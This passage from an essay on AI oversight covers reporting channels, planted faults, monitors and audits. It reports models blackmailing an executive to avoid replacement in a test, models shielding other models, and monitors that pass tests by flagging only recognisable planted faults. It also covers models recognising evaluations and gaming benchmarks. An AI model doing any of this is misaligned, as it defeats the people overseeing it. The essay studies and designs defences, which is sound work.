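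Models are also easy to deceive. Someone could plant forged emails for a rival company's model to find, so that it calls the police. A model often has only the files somebody has given it, whereas an employee can phone a colleague or look in a warehouse before accusing anyone. Customers may also stop trusting a model with private material if it might send that material to strangers. If a developer teaches a model to act against its users on its own judgement, the model may do so in other situations too.

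In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, once it has exhausted other options. But Anthropic asks Claude to basically rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. The third reason would apply even to a model with excellent judgement, since a regulator can't easily question it or check what it saw.

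None of these arguments counts against letting a model raise a concern with a designated person. There is also some evidence that models may take drastic steps less often when they have such a channel. Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, tested ten models in a scenario where a model facing replacement could blackmail an executive. Without safeguards, the models blackmailed the executive in 38.7 percent of trials. The rate fell to 1.2 percent when they could use an escalation channel outside the executive's control that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. However, the scenario was artificial and concerned a threat to the model, not wrongdoing by its employer.

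A sensible channel would let a model report only to a fixed recipient. The report would cite the relevant records and separate what the model saw from what it inferred. Software could merge reports about the same event, so that a thousand copies of a model count as one witness. A person would then check the evidence before anyone made an accusation. If this check passed 1% of false reports and 90% of true ones, the 1,010 daily reports in the example would shrink to about 19, of which nine would be true.

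Who receives a report matters as much for models as for people. A report about a manager shouldn't go to that manager, so a company could send its models' reports to an audit committee or to the model's developer. Neither would help if the developer were the wrongdoer, because it controls both the model and the channel. Models that protect other models may not report another AI's wrongdoing.

One partial answer is to have several people from different parts of the organisation, and perhaps an outside auditor, read the reports. Whistleblower laws can protect these readers because they would be employees or contractors, and they could take a serious report to a regulator if the company suppressed it. Someone would still have to risk their career to act on the model's evidence.

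## Testing whether anyone would object

An empty reporting channel, a rollup that nobody has challenged or an agent that no monitor has flagged could mean either that nothing is wrong or that nobody is watching.

### What silence is worth

Suppose an operator is 80 percent sure that somebody checks its results. It expects a fault in one period out of 1,000 and assumes that anyone watching would catch it. A watched system then stays silent for 1,000 periods only if no fault occurs, which has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. An unwatched system is always silent. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, the operator's confidence that someone is watching should fall to

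(0.8 × 0.37) / (0.8 × 0.37 + 0.2), or about 60 percent.

After 3,000 silent periods, it should be about 17 percent. A long quiet record here makes it less likely that anyone is watching, even though the silence may feel reassuring.

If faults never occur, there will be silence whether or not anyone is watching, so the operator's confidence that someone is watching should stay at 80 percent. Usually the operator doesn't know the fault rate. Suppose it thinks the rate is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 1,000 periods. After 1,000 silent periods, its confidence that someone is watching falls only to 73 percent, and the chance that the system produces faults at all falls from 50 to 33 percent. But the chance of the dangerous case, in which the system produces faults and nobody is watching, rises from 10 to 13 percent.

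Large rollups have seen few real attacks, so we can learn little about their challengers from how few disputes they have had. Agreement between AI checkers can be just as uninformative. In the worst case Gorbett and colleagues report, 37 percent of the claims two models both accepted were false. Looking for contradictions, which doesn't require an answer key, could establish only that at least 11 percent were false.

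### Planting faults on purpose

An operator can learn much more by planting a known fault and seeing whether anyone objects. If a watcher would catch 90 percent of faults, a single planted fault that draws no objection lowers the operator's confidence from 80 to 29 percent. In the example, the same drop would take about 2,300 silent periods.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposes TrueBit, a system for running large computations on behalf of Ethereum. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought it unrealistic to expect even one honest person to check for free in a large public system. To overcome the verifier's dilemma, TrueBit guarantees that there will be some errors to find by requiring the proposer to submit a wrong answer in about one task in 1,000.

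The proposer publishes the hashes of two answers, one right and one wrong, and a random draw decides which one it puts forward. The draw combines the next Ethereum block's hash with a secret number the proposer has already committed to. Nobody can predict the result before the proposer has fixed both answers, and only the proposer knows it while checkers decide whether to object. If someone objects to the wrong answer, the proposer reveals the secret to prove that the error was forced, then supplies the right answer, and the challenger wins a jackpot.

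If a check costs $10, a lone checker needs a jackpot of at least $10,000 to break even. When k checkers object, each gets the jackpot divided by 2ᵏ⁻¹. Two checkers share the whole jackpot, but ten get only about 2 percent of it in total, so nobody gains by objecting under several names.

Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that clients of the scheme would have to pay 5 to 50 times the cost of the task itself for verification, partly because people dislike irregular income. People may also try to win the jackpot without checking, for example by getting the proposer to tell them that an error was forced.

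*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) replaces forced errors with a requirement that every chosen solver submit an answer, so a lazy solver can't stay silent. If the answers differ, a dispute begins. Outsiders may still object.

Developers can test AI judges in a similar way, by comparing their verdicts with an answer key that the judges never see. Only such a comparison showed that the small Qwen model trained on school mathematics had become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

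The system must remove planted faults before they do harm, and someone other than the proposer should keep the list of them. Publishing a hash of the list in advance stops anyone from later passing off a real fault as a test. A company can hardly stage a crime to test its whistleblower channel, but it can submit test reports and time the response. This shows how the recipient handles reports, but not whether frightened employees would submit any.

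### Why people miss rare faults

People are worse at finding things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets that appear in 10 percent of images or fewer. The same paper cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners.

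When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains. They also raise fewer false alarms. A team of reviewers that works quickly and rarely makes false accusations may therefore have stopped looking properly.

Many airports test baggage screeners with software that projects pictures of guns or bombs onto X-ray images of real bags. The software notifies screeners immediately when they have found a fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes this as a way to make targets more frequent, give screeners feedback and measure their performance. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard may have to retrain.

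In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting targets also helps people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one screen in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 planted Ts, with feedback, into 250 ordinary screens, the students found more of the real ones and raised no more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, planting increased detection from 68.0 to 75.6 percent.

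Eye tracking in that experiment showed that the students looked at about as many letters as before, but looked first at those resembling the target that Becker and colleagues had planted most often. This fits the most important limit they found, which is that when students searched for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. If an operator plants only backdoors, reviewers may therefore get better at finding backdoors but not leaked passwords.

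Adding a second reader may work as well as planting cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Rewards also help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards for different targets were unequal, but how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward. A large reward for catching a rare problem may therefore not be enough to keep human checkers alert.

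The person who reviews an AI monitor's flags can lose concentration after a quiet month. The monitor doesn't have this problem if it judges each action separately, with no memory of earlier ones.

### How many planted faults are enough

If checkers miss a share m of planted faults, the chance that they catch n in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. Checkers with a miss rate of 1 percent would catch 300 in a row only 4.9 percent of the time. So after 300 catches without a miss, an operator can be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below about 1 percent. When there are no misses, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of tests. One miss in 300 raises the limit to 1.6 percent, and two raise it to 2.1 percent.

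The number of catches needed depends on how much harm a miss would do. In the earlier example of a provider with a $100,000 deposit, cheating was profitable only if more than one false result in eleven got through. Catching 32 false results in a row would show that the rate is lower than that. Many more catches would be needed if a miss could cause a leak that no deposit could compensate for.

These limits apply only to faults like the planted ones. Suppose 80 percent of real faults resemble them and the other 20 percent are of a kind nobody thought to plant. Even after 300 catches in a row, the overall miss rate could be as high as 20.8 percent, because checkers might miss all the unfamiliar faults. Planting the same backdoor 300 times is little better than planting it once. Designers can get more variety by reusing faults from past incidents, or by paying an outside team for every fault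 it gets past the checkers.

The results also go out of date. At one planted fault a day, 300 tests take about ten months. An operator that replaces its monitor every two months gets only 60 tests of each version, enough to show a miss rate below about 5 percent.

### Models that recognise a test

A monitor that can tell planted faults from real ones can pass every test while missing every real fault. Suppose an untrusted monitor flags only the faults it recognises as planted. If it recognises 99 percent of them, it has a 5 percent chance of catching 300 in a row. If it recognises 99.9 percent, the chance is 74 percent, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the monitor would catch real faults.

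The same problem affects tests of whether a model will misbehave. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. METR (2026) disagreed with an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly over how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, and this concern is relevant there too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses models' awareness of being tested as a problem for fixed evaluations, which the company combines with monitoring and adversarial audits.

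Operators can make tests harder to recognise by taking real logs and changing them as little as possible. They can then ask a separate model to sort the planted cases from the real ones. If it succeeds, the monitor probably can too, but failure is only weak evidence that the monitor can't, because the monitor may be better at recognising the habits of its own copies. Asking the monitor whether it can spot the planted cases is also weak evidence, since a monitor trying to pass the test has a reason to say it can't.

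Some planted faults should also stay out of training. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to game the benchmarks.

### When an outside reviewer finds the evidence inadequate

Anthropic's August report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

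They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A reassuring result is little evidence of low risk if the method would have given it either way, just as a lack of reported problems is little evidence of safety when nobody is monitoring the system. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A risk that is low because models lack capability may not stay low with the next model.

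Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such objections can have an effect. In May, METR (2026) reported that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

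Giving a reviewer more access doesn't necessarily give the public more to examine. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Contracts should therefore guarantee reviewers the right to publish unfavourable conclusions and to state what kind of evidence is missing.

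### An acceptance check

Before relying on a scheme, a designer can test each of the six conditions for one challenger to be enough.

| Condition | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the fault | Share of varied planted faults that nobody flags | Most misses are of one type, or reviews keep getting faster |
| Objecting pays | Average gain or loss from checking, including checks that find nothing | Checkers leave during quiet periods |
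| Nobody has bought or recruited the checkers | Number of independent owners and models, and the cost of silencing them all | A monitor catches fewer faults in work by its own copies |
| The objection arrives in time | Time for the largest legitimate objection to reach the judge, at night and under heavy load | The proposer can block or delay the route |
| The challenger wins | How often the judge dismisses true objections and upholds false ones | The judge upholds nearly everything or nearly nothing |
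| The ruling undoes the harm | Share of the loss that a rehearsed reversal recovers | Nobody has rehearsed a reversal |

A full drill, which follows a planted fault from detection to reversal, tests most of these conditions together. Suppose a designer wants to show that 99 percent of faults end in a correction. If all six conditions are equally reliable, each has to hold 99.83 percent of the time, and confirming that separately would take about 1,800 successes per condition. Three hundred successful drills would show the same thing directly. Separate measurements still help explain why a drill failed.

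Bribery needs to be assessed separately from drills, because no proposer will pay checkers to overlook a planted fault. Drills also can't show that the scheme would withstand a proposer who studies it for weaknesses, so people whose job is to beat it should do part of the testing.

### What to do if the scheme fails the check

The simplest fallback is to require approval before each action. If nobody responds, the action doesn't happen, so an absent checker causes a delay instead of letting a fault through. Of the usual fallbacks, only this one helps reliably when harm is irreversible. But it takes a lot of time, and an approver who sees one bad action in 10,000 may start approving out of habit. Planted faults can reveal when that has happened.

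Requiring several sign-offs makes a missed fault less likely. If three approvers each miss 30 percent of faults independently, all three miss 2.7 percent. If each also rejects 2 percent of sound actions, nearly 6 percent of sound actions get held up. One honest approver can still stop a fault, and an approver who does nothing now stops it too. Approvers should decide without seeing each other's answers, because otherwise the second may trust the first. Becker and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether having two people search reduces the tendency to miss rare targets. Approvers who share a blind spot will also miss the same faults, however many have to sign.

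Random full audits, in which someone redoes the work from scratch, show how many faults get through. If 300 randomly chosen accepted results contain no fault, the operator can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of all accepted results are faulty. Audits are better at catching faults that recur. If an operator audits a tenth of all results, a single fault has a 90 percent chance of escaping, but a proposer that repeats the fault 30 times has only a 4 percent chance of escaping every audit.

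An operator could also direct some audits towards likely errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector that used two models' internal activity to rank claims both had accepted by how likely they were to be false. On familiar material, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82 percent of the time. On datasets it had not seen, this fell to 64 to 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Targeted audits should therefore supplement random ones, which the operator still needs to estimate the overall fault rate.

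An emergency stop limits the damage from a fault once somebody knows about it, though it doesn't find faults. If a fault costs $10,000 an hour, stopping the system after one hour instead of sixty saves $590,000. The agent has to be unable to interfere with the stop, and the stop should not depend on checkers who may be failing to report faults. One option is to stop the system automatically when two planted faults in a row go unflagged. If nobody is watching, the system stops after the second planted fault. If checkers are watching but independently miss 1 percent of planted faults, any given pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a needless stop.
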